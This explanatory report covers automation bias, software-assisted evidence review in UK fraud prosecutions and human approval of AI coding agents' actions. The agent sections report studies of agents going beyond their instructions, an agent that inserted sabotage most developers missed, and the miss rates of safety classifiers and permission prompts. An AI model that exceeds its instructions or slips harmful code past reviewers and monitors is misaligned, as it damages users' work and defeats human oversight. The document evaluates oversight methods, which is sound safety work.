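Many reviewers now check a machine's answers, and they may accept wrong ones or stop looking for problems the machine doesn't flag. Psychologists call this automation bias. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that flagged events. All the students had the same accurate instruments. When the computer failed to flag an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time.

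Workload makes a large difference to how well people catch failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant, and about four-fifths when it had varied. People who only monitored the system caught failures efficiently in both conditions. People usually buy automated tools because they are busy with other work, and this result suggests that trusting the tool does the most harm in that situation.

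Recent experiments with AI show similar but less dramatic results. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, though it seemed to make the experts rely more on bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic advice from a chatbot to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, while those who received unaltered advice scored 85%.

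Both experiments are small, and neither required anyone to check hundreds of answers in a row. People in an experiment also know that someone is studying their judgment, which probably makes them more careful than usual. The pathologists had also formed their own opinions before they saw the machine's output, which a reviewer with thousands of documents waiting is unlikely to do.

### What grows with volume

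Too little time per item, fading attention, rare targets and trust in a tool can all make a reviewer miss the same document, but a larger file affects these causes differently.

If a file doubles in size while the staff and the deadline stay the same, reviewers have half as long for each document. Careful reading is slower than planners tend to assume. Roitblat and colleagues report that volunteers in a 2008 American exercise, mostly law students, reviewed 21.5 documents an hour. At that speed the average SFO case would take about 134 reviewer-years, not the 48 implied by 60 documents an hour. Lack of time also affects searches, because lawyers who cannot read 10,000 results add terms to the query. Hiring more people or extending the deadline would help with both problems.

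Attention fades the longer someone works without a break. A larger file makes this worse only if managers respond with longer shifts, as Verizon's seven-day weeks suggest they sometimes do. Fading attention should be the easiest of the four to control.

Investigations usually grow by taking in more devices and people further from the alleged crime, so disclosable documents become a smaller share of the file. Size alone would not make them rarer if the added material had the same proportion. Hiring more reviewers does not help, because each one faces the same low prevalence. A good search would narrow the file and raise prevalence among the documents people read, but it could exclude some disclosable ones that nobody would then see.

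People trust a tool more when it has a record of being right, and the multitasking experiments suggest that this trust does more harm as the checker's workload rises. A large volume of material therefore increases the harm indirectly, by giving people a reason to use the tool and less time to question its output.

Reviewers would miss more documents as the volume grew, even if none of these problems got worse. A reviewer with 80% recall misses 10 of 50 disclosable documents and 100 of 500. A single missed document can collapse a trial, as a written minute did in the Serco case.

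A better tool also makes fewer errors, which may make each one easier to miss. In laboratory experiments, making targets rarer without changing anything else has raised the share people miss from about 10% to as much as 40%. Suppose the same happens to someone checking a machine's answers. If the machine is wrong half the time and the checker misses 10% of its errors, 5% of all answers are wrong and uncorrected. If the machine improves to being wrong 2% of the time but the checker now misses 40% of its errors, the share of answers left wrong falls to 0.8%. The combination is much safer, but uncorrected errors fall only about sixfold while the machine's errors fall 25-fold.

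## Software that ranks and summarises evidence

Someone who opens documents in no particular order may read for days without finding one that helps the defence, and such documents are easier to miss because they are rare. In technology-assisted review, software estimates how likely each document is to matter, and people read the likeliest first. They should therefore find most of what they are looking for early, and can eventually stop without reading the rest.

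### From the first labels to a stopping rule

Fisher's Home Office review describes the usual procedure. An officer reads some of the documents and labels each one relevant or not relevant, and the software looks for features that distinguish the two groups. In a simple version, it gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in the relevant documents and negative if it is less common. A document's score is the sum of its words' weights. If "margin" has a weight of 1.1, "board" 0.4 and "lunch" −0.8, a document containing the first two words scores 1.5, and one that also contains "lunch" scores 0.7. The software ranks the unread documents by score. The officer reads from the top and marks whether each document is in fact relevant, and the software uses these decisions to adjust the weights and rank the remaining documents again.

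Software trained on labels that follow the law's wide definition of relevance would not narrow the file much. The SFO's system can instead rank the documents most likely to meet the disclosure test first.

Fisher warns that the process depends on accurate early decisions. Mislabelling a document also affects how the software ranks similar ones, whereas a mistake in manual review usually affects only that document. If the two Serco reviewers who thought applying the "potentially disclosable" tag was not their job had been training such a system, it would have learned to rank board minutes as unhelpful to the defence.

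The same software can also catch mistakes by sending a file back for a second look when an officer rejects it but the model scores it highly. This might have helped in the Serco case, where the files held several versions of the same minute and one of them briefly had the right tag.

Ranking by itself saves no reading. In Fisher's description of the SFO's practice, a person still considers every item, only in a better order. To save time, somebody has to decide when to stop. One possible rule is to stop after 2,000 consecutive documents with nothing disclosable. That is reasonable if the remaining disclosable documents resemble those already found, but a different kind of disclosable document could be ranked much further down. If a model's only examples of helpful documents are emails about invoices, it is unlikely to give a high score to a helpful board minute.

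### What a discard sample can prove

The usual check is a discard sample. Suppose a team has 5 million documents, reads the 200,000 with the highest scores and sets aside the other 4.8 million. It then reads a random sample of 1,500 from those set aside and finds nothing disclosable. This takes 25 hours at 60 documents an hour, and the result sounds reassuring.

If a share *p* of the discarded documents is disclosable, the chance that 1,500 random ones include none is (1 − *p*) raised to the power of 1,500. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%, or roughly three divided by the sample size. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.2% of the discarded documents are disclosable, but that could still be about 9,600 of the 4.8 million.

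The true number may be far lower, perhaps zero, since 9,600 is a plausible upper limit given the sample. Whether missing 9,600 documents would be acceptable depends on how many disclosable documents the team has already found. If it has found 40,000, its recall is at least 81%, but if it has found 1,000, its recall could be as low as 9%. A prosecutor who reports only that the sample was clean leaves out recall, the figure the court most needs.

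To show that recall was at least 80% after finding 1,000 relevant documents, the team would have to establish that it had missed no more than 250. It would need to check a sample of about 57,500 documents and find no relevant ones, which would take one person roughly half a year. That is a lot of reading for a check, though reading the whole collection would take 48 years.

If the sample turns up one disclosable document in 1,500, about 3,200 are probably missing, so it would be a mistake for the team to hand over that one and carry on.

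These calculations assume that the reader recognises every disclosable document in the sample. If the reader misses one in five, the upper limit rises from 9,600 to 12,000. A reader who knows that the documents come from the reject pile may well miss more, because they expect to find nothing. A supervisor could mix in documents already known to be disclosable, without telling the reader which they are. Blair and Maron similarly hid their samples among ordinary search results.

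A team can get more from the same effort by sampling where mistakes are most likely. If it sampled 1,500 of the 100,000 documents just below the cut-off and found none that were relevant, it could estimate that at most about 200 had been missed there. It would still need to check some random documents from the other 4.7 million, which could include board minutes that the model had ranked near the bottom.

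### Comparisons with human reviewers

The best-known evidence for technology-assisted review dates from 2011. Grossman and Cormack used results from a 2009 research exercise on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron to compare manual reviewers, who read documents one by one, with two teams that used software. Over five topics, the software teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, against 59% and 32% for the manual reviewers. The software teams read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

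The difference in precision was far too large to be chance, but the difference in recall, which matters more to a defendant, was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gave good evidence that software could greatly reduce the reading without finding less, and weaker evidence that it found more.

The comparison probably favoured the software. Grossman and Cormack chose the two software teams because both were likely to do well, and Cormack had belonged to one of them. Only the software teams could appeal against decisions they disagreed with, and those appeals helped to settle which answers counted as correct. The manual reviewers were mostly students and volunteers, not lawyers who knew the case. One of the software teams also relied largely on rules that experts had written by hand, rather than on a model trained on labelled documents.

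Roitblat and colleagues had already tested two automated systems on the Verizon documents. Measured against the original attorneys' decisions, the systems' recall was 46% and 53%, about the same as the two human teams'. The systems' precision was 27% and just under 30%, while neither human team exceeded 20%. The attorneys' decisions were an equally poor standard for judging the software and the human teams. On this evidence, software was about as good as experienced reviewers at finding relevant documents and somewhat better at leaving out irrelevant ones.

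With a language model, a lawyer can describe in ordinary words what to look for instead of labelling thousands of examples. Some of the strongest results come from medicine, where researchers must find every study that meets a written set of criteria. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared a system built on language models with the usual method of having two people screen each study. The system found 97% of the studies that met the criteria, while the people found 82%. Both wrongly accepted about 2% of the studies that should have been excluded. Models have improved considerably since then.

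Criminal disclosure is harder in some ways. Medical abstracts are tidy and written to explain what was done, whereas people discussing a fraud often avoid being clear. Disclosable documents may also be much rarer. If a collection of 5 million contained 1,000 of them and the same rates applied, the system would find 967 but also select about 105,000 others. One person could read everything it selected in about a year, compared with 48 years for the whole collection, but 33 disclosable documents would be missed. The rates may not carry over to disclosure material, and a prosecutor could find out only by testing the system on it.

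### The SFO's move to Axcelerate

Around 2018, the SFO began putting new cases on Axcelerate, a review system made by OpenText. Older cases stayed on Autonomy until the SFO moved them between May 2021 and April 2025, many only for archiving, according to a list it released. The Balli case moved in June 2023, nine months after its trial began, so the team was apparently still using Autonomy when the case reached the jury.

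Axcelerate can rank documents by machine learning, but the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) seems to have been slow to use this. The SFO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025) mentions a "successful pilot" of technology-assisted review, about six years after the first cases went onto the system. "Successful" could mean that the pilot saved time or found what careful reviewers would have found, and a defendant would care mainly about the second. The SFO told the Law Gazette in 2026 that it was using these features to make reviews more efficient at each stage. In the same article, defence lawyers called the system "light years behind" those in the private sector.

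In February 2024 the SFO discovered that it had set Axcelerate up wrongly. Searches had missed some documents because of how those documents were formatted. Wagstaff, the SFO's interim director of legal services, later described what was almost certainly the same fault in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, as an "encoding issue" that affected how some words appeared in documents loaded into the system. Computers store letters as numbers. If software reads those numbers using the wrong table, "café" may turn into odd symbols, and a search for the correct word will not find it. The SFO has not published which words or characters were affected.

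The Financial Times made the fault public that April. Peters & Peters' *Serious Fraud Office reviews cases after software problems* (2024) summarised the newspaper's report on 29 April. By coincidence, HMCPSI (2024) published its inspection of the SFO's disclosure work the next day, with a favourable section headed "Benefits of moving to Axcelerate". The inspectors may well have been right about the benefits, since a system can be better than its predecessor in most respects and still have been set up badly. Bad setup is hard to discover without running searches that have known answers.

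The SFO reconfigured the system for new material, then spent some months repairing the material already on it. During this work, its director told Fisher that no significant new results had emerged. By February 2025 the repair was complete, and Wagstaff wrote that the SFO had told all relevant defendants in its court cases and remained confident in the system.

Outsiders have had trouble checking this. When someone asked how many cases the fault had affected and how many defendants had been told, the Serious Fraud Office (2024) refused to answer the first question and said it had no central count for the second because each case team wrote its own letters. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, accepted that the number of cases could help suspects in secret investigations work out what the SFO was doing. But he rejected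 the SFO's claim that it didn't have the number of defendants, since it could count its letters, and ordered it to answer that question again.

The missing count is more worrying than the refusal. The SFO's managers may have asked every team to confirm that it had written to the right people, and if so, they had good grounds for their public assurance. If they had no record of that kind, they were relying on unchecked good news, as in the G4S case.

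It is also unclear what "significant" meant to the director. The SFO's review of the punctuation fault in Autonomy shows why this matters. The SFO ran corrected searches in four old cases and found 23,648 additional items, none of which it thought might cast doubt on a conviction. That was the proper test for a closed case, but it is narrower than the pre-trial disclosure test, which is whether an item might have helped the defence. An email could have met the disclosure test because it was useful for cross-examining a witness, without making the conviction unsafe. The review therefore cannot show that the original searches missed nothing disclosable.

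The container files that Autonomy had failed to open came from a case over alleged bribery at London Mining. The SFO moved that case to Axcelerate in December 2022 but did not find the missing files for nearly three more years. Luxton (2026), the SFO's director of operations, estimated in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that the fault might have affected about 20 cases, and said that it did not affect Axcelerate. The review of those cases was still going on when HSF Kramer described it in *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 annual report*.

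A discard sample could have exposed the encoding fault, because the documents were in the system and a person opening one might have noticed the garbled words. But the software never unpacked the files affected by the container fault, so no sample could have included them. To find that fault, somebody has to compare what went into the system with what came out, starting with the files it could not open. In London Mining there were just over 40 such containers, few enough for one person to go through by hand.

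Better searching would not solve every problem with the SFO's files. According to Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials*, an oversight body warned that the SFO had no reliable way to track confidential legal communications and called this a "significant risk" to its cases. The G4S team had forgotten about more than 4,000 quarantined documents for much the same reason.

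### Schedules that software writes

Once reviewers have found the relevant documents, they still have to list them. Ordinary software can produce a metadata schedule without AI, giving details such as each document's author, recipients, date, subject line, folder and attachments. Fisher estimates that software could extract the metadata for the 140,000 search hits in the Balli case in a few hours at most.

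Metadata is consistent and recorded automatically, but it is often uninformative. An email with the subject "Re: Thursday" could be about lunch or a bribe. A defendant who knows the people and dates involved could still use the list to narrow down what to ask for, which the description of the Serco minute did not make possible.

Generative AI can instead read each document and write a description. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority that investigated the scheme in R v R, has piloted this on real cases, using software designed to work with review systems such as Relativity. Fisher knew of the pilots but did not give an error rate for the descriptions. He worried that the model might invent something or leave out a detail that an officer who knew the case would recognise as important.

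The second problem may be harder to notice. "Minutes of a divisional board meeting, including financial matters" would be an accurate description of the Serco minute but nearly useless to the defence. Anybody who opens the document can see that a description is wrong if it mentions a meeting that never happened, but they would find no error in this one. Telling the model what the defence disputes would probably help, provided somebody updates these instructions when the defence statement arrives.

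Somebody also has to check the descriptions. Comparing all 140,000 in a case like Balli with the original documents would mean reading everything again. Sampling is much quicker, but the arithmetic is the same as for discarded documents. If a checker checks 300 descriptions and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the total, or 1,400 entries on the schedule, could still be misleading. The checker should also read each sampled document in full, because a description can be true and still leave out something important.

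### The government's decisions of July 2026

The Home Office accepted most of Fisher's proposals on technology, along with some from Sir Brian Leveson's review of the courts.

| Proposal | Government's answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Let officers and prosecutors use technology to find disclosable material without reading every item | Yes | Amend the code of practice |
| Allow metadata schedules alongside written descriptions and block listing | Yes | Amend the code and issue guidance |
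| Use AI to help write schedules | Yes, with modifications | Pilots, then gradual introduction |
| Write a protocol on AI for all the agencies | Yes | Draft it with police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges |
| Set up a forum to agree measures of accuracy and security | Yes, with modifications | Find out which existing groups already do this |
| Make an officer certify that the software was set up and used correctly | No personal certificate | Refer to checks across the whole organisation |
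| Let the defence propose search terms and see the results | In principle | Ask the judiciary and the committee that writes court rules to consider how |

The announcement, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, promised "legislating to allow the use of AI". The change is smaller than this suggests. It is mainly a revision to the code of practice, which ministers can make without a new Act, and the Court of Appeal had already held in R v R that prosecutors need not read everything. Still, a clear statement in the code should reassure officers who were afraid to rely on a judgment. Changes to what prosecutors must tell the court, or to the defence's right to propose searches, may need new court rules.

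PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, will pilot tools that summarise digital material, "with a view to scaling across all police forces in 2027". The Home Office also promised to validate AI-assisted schedules in real working conditions before wider adoption. Validation could be finished in time for a 2027 rollout if the pilots go quickly and well, but announcing the date in advance puts some pressure on the evaluators. Ministers are also piloting an AI tool that summarises cases for judges, and may pilot a special court procedure for the largest disclosure exercises.

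The Home Office says technology should help people think about disclosure and must not replace their legal duties or professional judgment. Tools for writing schedules must operate under "appropriate human oversight". The planned protocol will cover accountability, testing, record-keeping and bias, so that others can examine how an agency used a tool. Ministers have not yet decided what counts as appropriate. They have set no minimum recall or sample size, and have left measures of accuracy to the new forum. A requirement for human oversight would achieve little if an officer could meet it by approving whatever the software ranked highest.

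Fisher wanted an officer to certify in each Crown Court case that advanced software was correctly configured and competently operated. Police and other agencies objected to personal certification, and ministers agreed with them. Neither personal certification nor an organisation-wide check would clearly have prevented the SFO's failures. An officer on the G4S case could have signed in good faith without knowing about the punctuation rule, and an organisation-wide check might have confirmed, correctly, that Autonomy worked as designed. A test result, such as whether the system found 50 planted documents, would be more useful to the court.

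Organisation-wide assurance also requires an outside examiner. Houssemayne du Boulay complains that the SFO lacks the external accreditation that dozens of police forces hold for their work on digital devices. The SFO replied that accreditation applies to a single site, so it must wait until the office has moved to new premises. The Serious Fraud Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) puts the move at the end of 2026.

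### Choosing from what the machine has chosen

Jake Eddison-Cook, a lawyer at the defence firm Peters & Peters, argues in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026) that the government's assurances about human judgment miss the point, because people will still make the decisions but on material that a machine has selected. The reforms would let prosecutors set documents aside without anyone having looked at them. If the defence suspects that the software has missed something, it is unclear what its lawyers can ask for, or from whom.

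The government responds that the tools will free officers from paperwork. Al Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, said that this would give them more time for "the professional judgement that technology can never replace". That may be true, but it does not address the objection, because officers cannot recognise the importance of an email they are never shown, however good their judgement and however much time they have.

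Machines have been selecting the material for years. Keyword searches set aside more than eight million documents in the Balli case alone, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study found only a fifth of the relevant documents that way. No agency can read everything in a case of this size, so it makes more sense to compare ranking software with keyword searches than with a careful officer who reads every page. The software may well find more of what helps the defence than keyword searches do.

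Eddison-Cook is more convincing about how easily the defence can challenge a selection. A defence lawyer can read a list of 200 search terms and notice that an important name is missing. It is much harder to tell from the weights of 50,000 words that the model ranks board minutes too low. With a language model, the lawyer can read the instructions, but small changes in their wording can alter the results. Well-funded defendants can hire experts to investigate these problems, but lawyers on legal aid often cannot.

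He suggests several remedies, including a regulator and a technical expert whom the two sides appoint jointly, as in civil cases. The expert would explain to the court how the prosecution had used its software, without reviewing the documents again. Eddison-Cook doubts that this could work for cases of four million documents, and worries about the cost. Size seems the smaller problem, because a sample of about 1,500 is enough to show that no more than 0.2% of the discarded documents are disclosable, whether there are four million of them or forty million. The expert could draw the sample and a lawyer outside the prosecution team could read it in a week. But 0.2% of forty million is 80,000 documents, so a larger case would need a larger sample to give the defendant the same protection.

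## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

An AI agent changes things as it works, whereas a seized document stays the same while it waits to be read. Makers of agents therefore often have them stop and ask a person before doing something that might cause damage. The best evidence on how people answer comes from coding agents, which write and run software, because their makers publish usage data. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, has published the most. Many of its figures come from announcements of features that replace these requests, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly the requests work.

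### From an instruction to a permission prompt

The user types an instruction, such as "fix the login page". The agent reads some files, edits the code, runs a test and uses the result to choose its next action. It continues until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users typically gave about four instructions per session, and each led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. A typical session therefore involves about 40 actions. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per instruction, which would take most adults about ten minutes to read.

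Only some actions need permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to show the user a request for approval, called a permission prompt, before running a command or modifying a file. Users of OpenAI's agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to the company's *running codex safely*. If half of the 40 actions needed permission, a session would produce 20 prompts, and five sessions a day would produce 100. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

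*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most commercial approval prompts show only the command, on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. It looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains and would have to open the file to judge the request properly. Prosecutors have the same difficulty when a disclosure schedule describes its items poorly.

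### Switching the prompts off

Many users avoid the prompts by approving everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

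Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is probably part of the reason. But users who have turned prompts off can no longer correct the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Few interruptions seem to have been about danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The most experienced users were also unusually keen, since reaching 750 sessions within about five months takes five sessions a day, and they may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

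It is hard to tell how much harm automatic approval does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of 290 problem reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, or 28% of all the reports, the user had approved actions automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks switched off. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the problem reports covered other circumstances, but they give no clear sign that automatic approval made trouble more likely.

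### What a 97% approval rate means

Users who do see prompts nearly always approve them. Anthropic first put the approval rate at 93% and then, in August 2026, at 97%, without saying what period or how many prompts either figure covers. People may have stopped reading the prompts, or nearly all the requests may be harmless, in which case a careful reader would approve them too.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve actions by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users are evidently willing to say no, but someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which does not show that they would notice a dangerous command. Better evidence for Anthropic's view is that, by June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. The commands they were still asked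 to approve should have been more doubtful than average, which makes the high approval rate a little more worrying.

But automated reviewers, which don't get fatigued, also approve nearly everything. OpenAI uses a separate agent to review Codex's requests to act outside its restricted workspace, and that agent approves around 99% of them. Anthropic's screening software blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. Unless both systems are far too lenient, most requests are harmless.

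Even an exact approval rate would not show whether users catch dangerous prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons. They would approve 96.9% of all prompts if they caught every dangerous one, and 97.0% if they caught none.

To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to grade a random sample of prompts for danger and compare how often users approved the dangerous and the harmless ones. Response times would also help, because a user who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. The most direct method is to plant requests that any careful reader should refuse.

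Surveys suggest that people check riskier requests more carefully. In 2026, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. But 77% said they were more careful when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

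That rationing has limits, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review, including 36% for using the internet or outside tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Approving at least one type this way was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%). It was more common among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This last difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Both surveys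 relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic also tested this directly. A research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's screening software blocked 89% of the same commands. The software blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the software had allowed.

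People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though testers who had seen that many prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by working faster. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main problem, because people missed about 83% even near the beginning. Some may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have understood the command. They also had little reason to care about a test project. A developer protecting their own work might do considerably better, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users catch dangerous commands, though it is still very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

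Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

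| Method | Prompts per person | Total time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Model screens first | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 40% |

The rules did badly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected enough to relax, though this is only a guess. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

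The model's screening made unrequested actions much more common, at seven prompts in ten instead of seven in 18, yet people blocked slightly fewer of them. Judging by the luggage experiments, they should have blocked more. But Yan's participants may have been deciding whether they wanted an action more than checking whether they had requested it. Most of those who saw a request to ring the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many people would welcome such a call. The 60% and Anthropic's 13.6% therefore measure rather different things.

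People can also overlook mistakes while feeling sure that they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault while the visible tests still passed. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39%). In 79% of the cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Self-rated skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's experienced users had become better at spotting errors.

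A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task in which the tests had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the effect is real, any extra care prompted by an occasional planted error would fade quickly.

### Several agents at once

Developers increasingly run several agents at once, which resembles the multitasking experiments in which people missed most of an automated system's failures. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who worked this way, most often with three sessions open. These developers lost track of which session was doing what, and overlooked agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer. The researchers then gave 16 developers a dashboard that summarised each agent's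 progress and flagged those that needed attention. With the dashboard, developers completed tasks 63% faster and supervised one more agent at peak, but felt no more in control and no more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment did not measure how many errors they caught.

Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. Even when a monitoring tool explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

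*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that helped with analysis and steering. The agents corrected many errors themselves, so those the person missed may still have been caught. None of these studies compared error detection with one agent to error detection with several, so the effect of adding agents is still mostly inferred from older research on automation.

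### Restricted workspaces

If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking them to approve every action may be less safe than asking them to approve fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument using a model of a reviewer who tires, not human data. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures illustrates it. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of which is dangerous, and the user catches 17% of dangerous requests in the first half and 5% in the second. On average, they have an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one. If a filter shows them only 20 prompts but includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, their chance rises to about 15%. That is still low, and the remaining danger depends mostly on what happens to the requests the user never sees.

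Developers have therefore tried to make most requests unnecessary by running agents in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network connections a program can use. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which Codex has no network access and can usually change only the current project. Commands can run without a prompt because they cannot reach much else, and Codex asks for approval when it needs to go outside the sandbox.

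Anthropic added sandboxing to Claude Code in October 2025 (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). In Anthropic's internal tests, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to an unofficial summary, *claude code sandboxing*. Cursor, another coding tool, found that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often, The Bitcoin Street Journal reported in *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

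These figures measure interruptions, not accidents prevented, so the case for sandboxes rests more on their boundaries holding when nobody is paying attention. But a boundary does not protect the files inside it, and somebody has to set it up correctly. The SFO's experience with search software suggests that this setup should be tested separately. A boundary that is too tight also brings back the approval prompts, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises organisations to adjust the boundary before they teach a reviewer to approve many routine requests.

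### Automatic screening

Auto mode, the screening software in Anthropic's experiment, decides most of the remaining requests without the user. It allows actions that only read files, as well as edits inside the project, which users can normally review and undo. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks the others. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

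Automatic review greatly reduces interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer than in manual mode. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

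The share of dangerous actions the classifier catches depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. Anthropic advised against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

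An outside test was much less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of dangerous tasks on one set, and blocked harmless versions of the tasks equally often. The paper's own system, CAPER, blocked 63% of the harmful commands and 2% of the harmless versions. CAPER's designers had an interest in finding a test that existing products fail, and Anthropic had a similar interest in showing that its product succeeds. Even so, the gap between 89% and 3.9% is large enough that a buyer should not assume either figure applies to their own work. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that screening was better than asking people to click constantly, but noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

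The closest thing to a measurement of harm prevented comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model checked each one for serious damage that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such damage in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That is encouraging, but the users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm. Anthropic could get a better answer by randomly assigning willing users to either mode and counting serious accidents across all their sessions. Because serious accidents are rare, the trial would need a great many sessions, which Anthropic has.

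### Plans and summaries

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products that ask users to approve a plan before the agent starts, instead of approving each step. This suits some developers. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposed system for adjusting how often agents ask, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans, perhaps because a plan, unlike many commands, describes a purpose they can judge.

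But users can't tell from a plan to "clean up old files" which files the agent will delete. If they approve the plan, they still need a sandbox or a classifier to limit or screen individual actions, and a way to find out when the agent departs from the plan. No experiment described here measured whether approving plans prevents more harm than approving steps.

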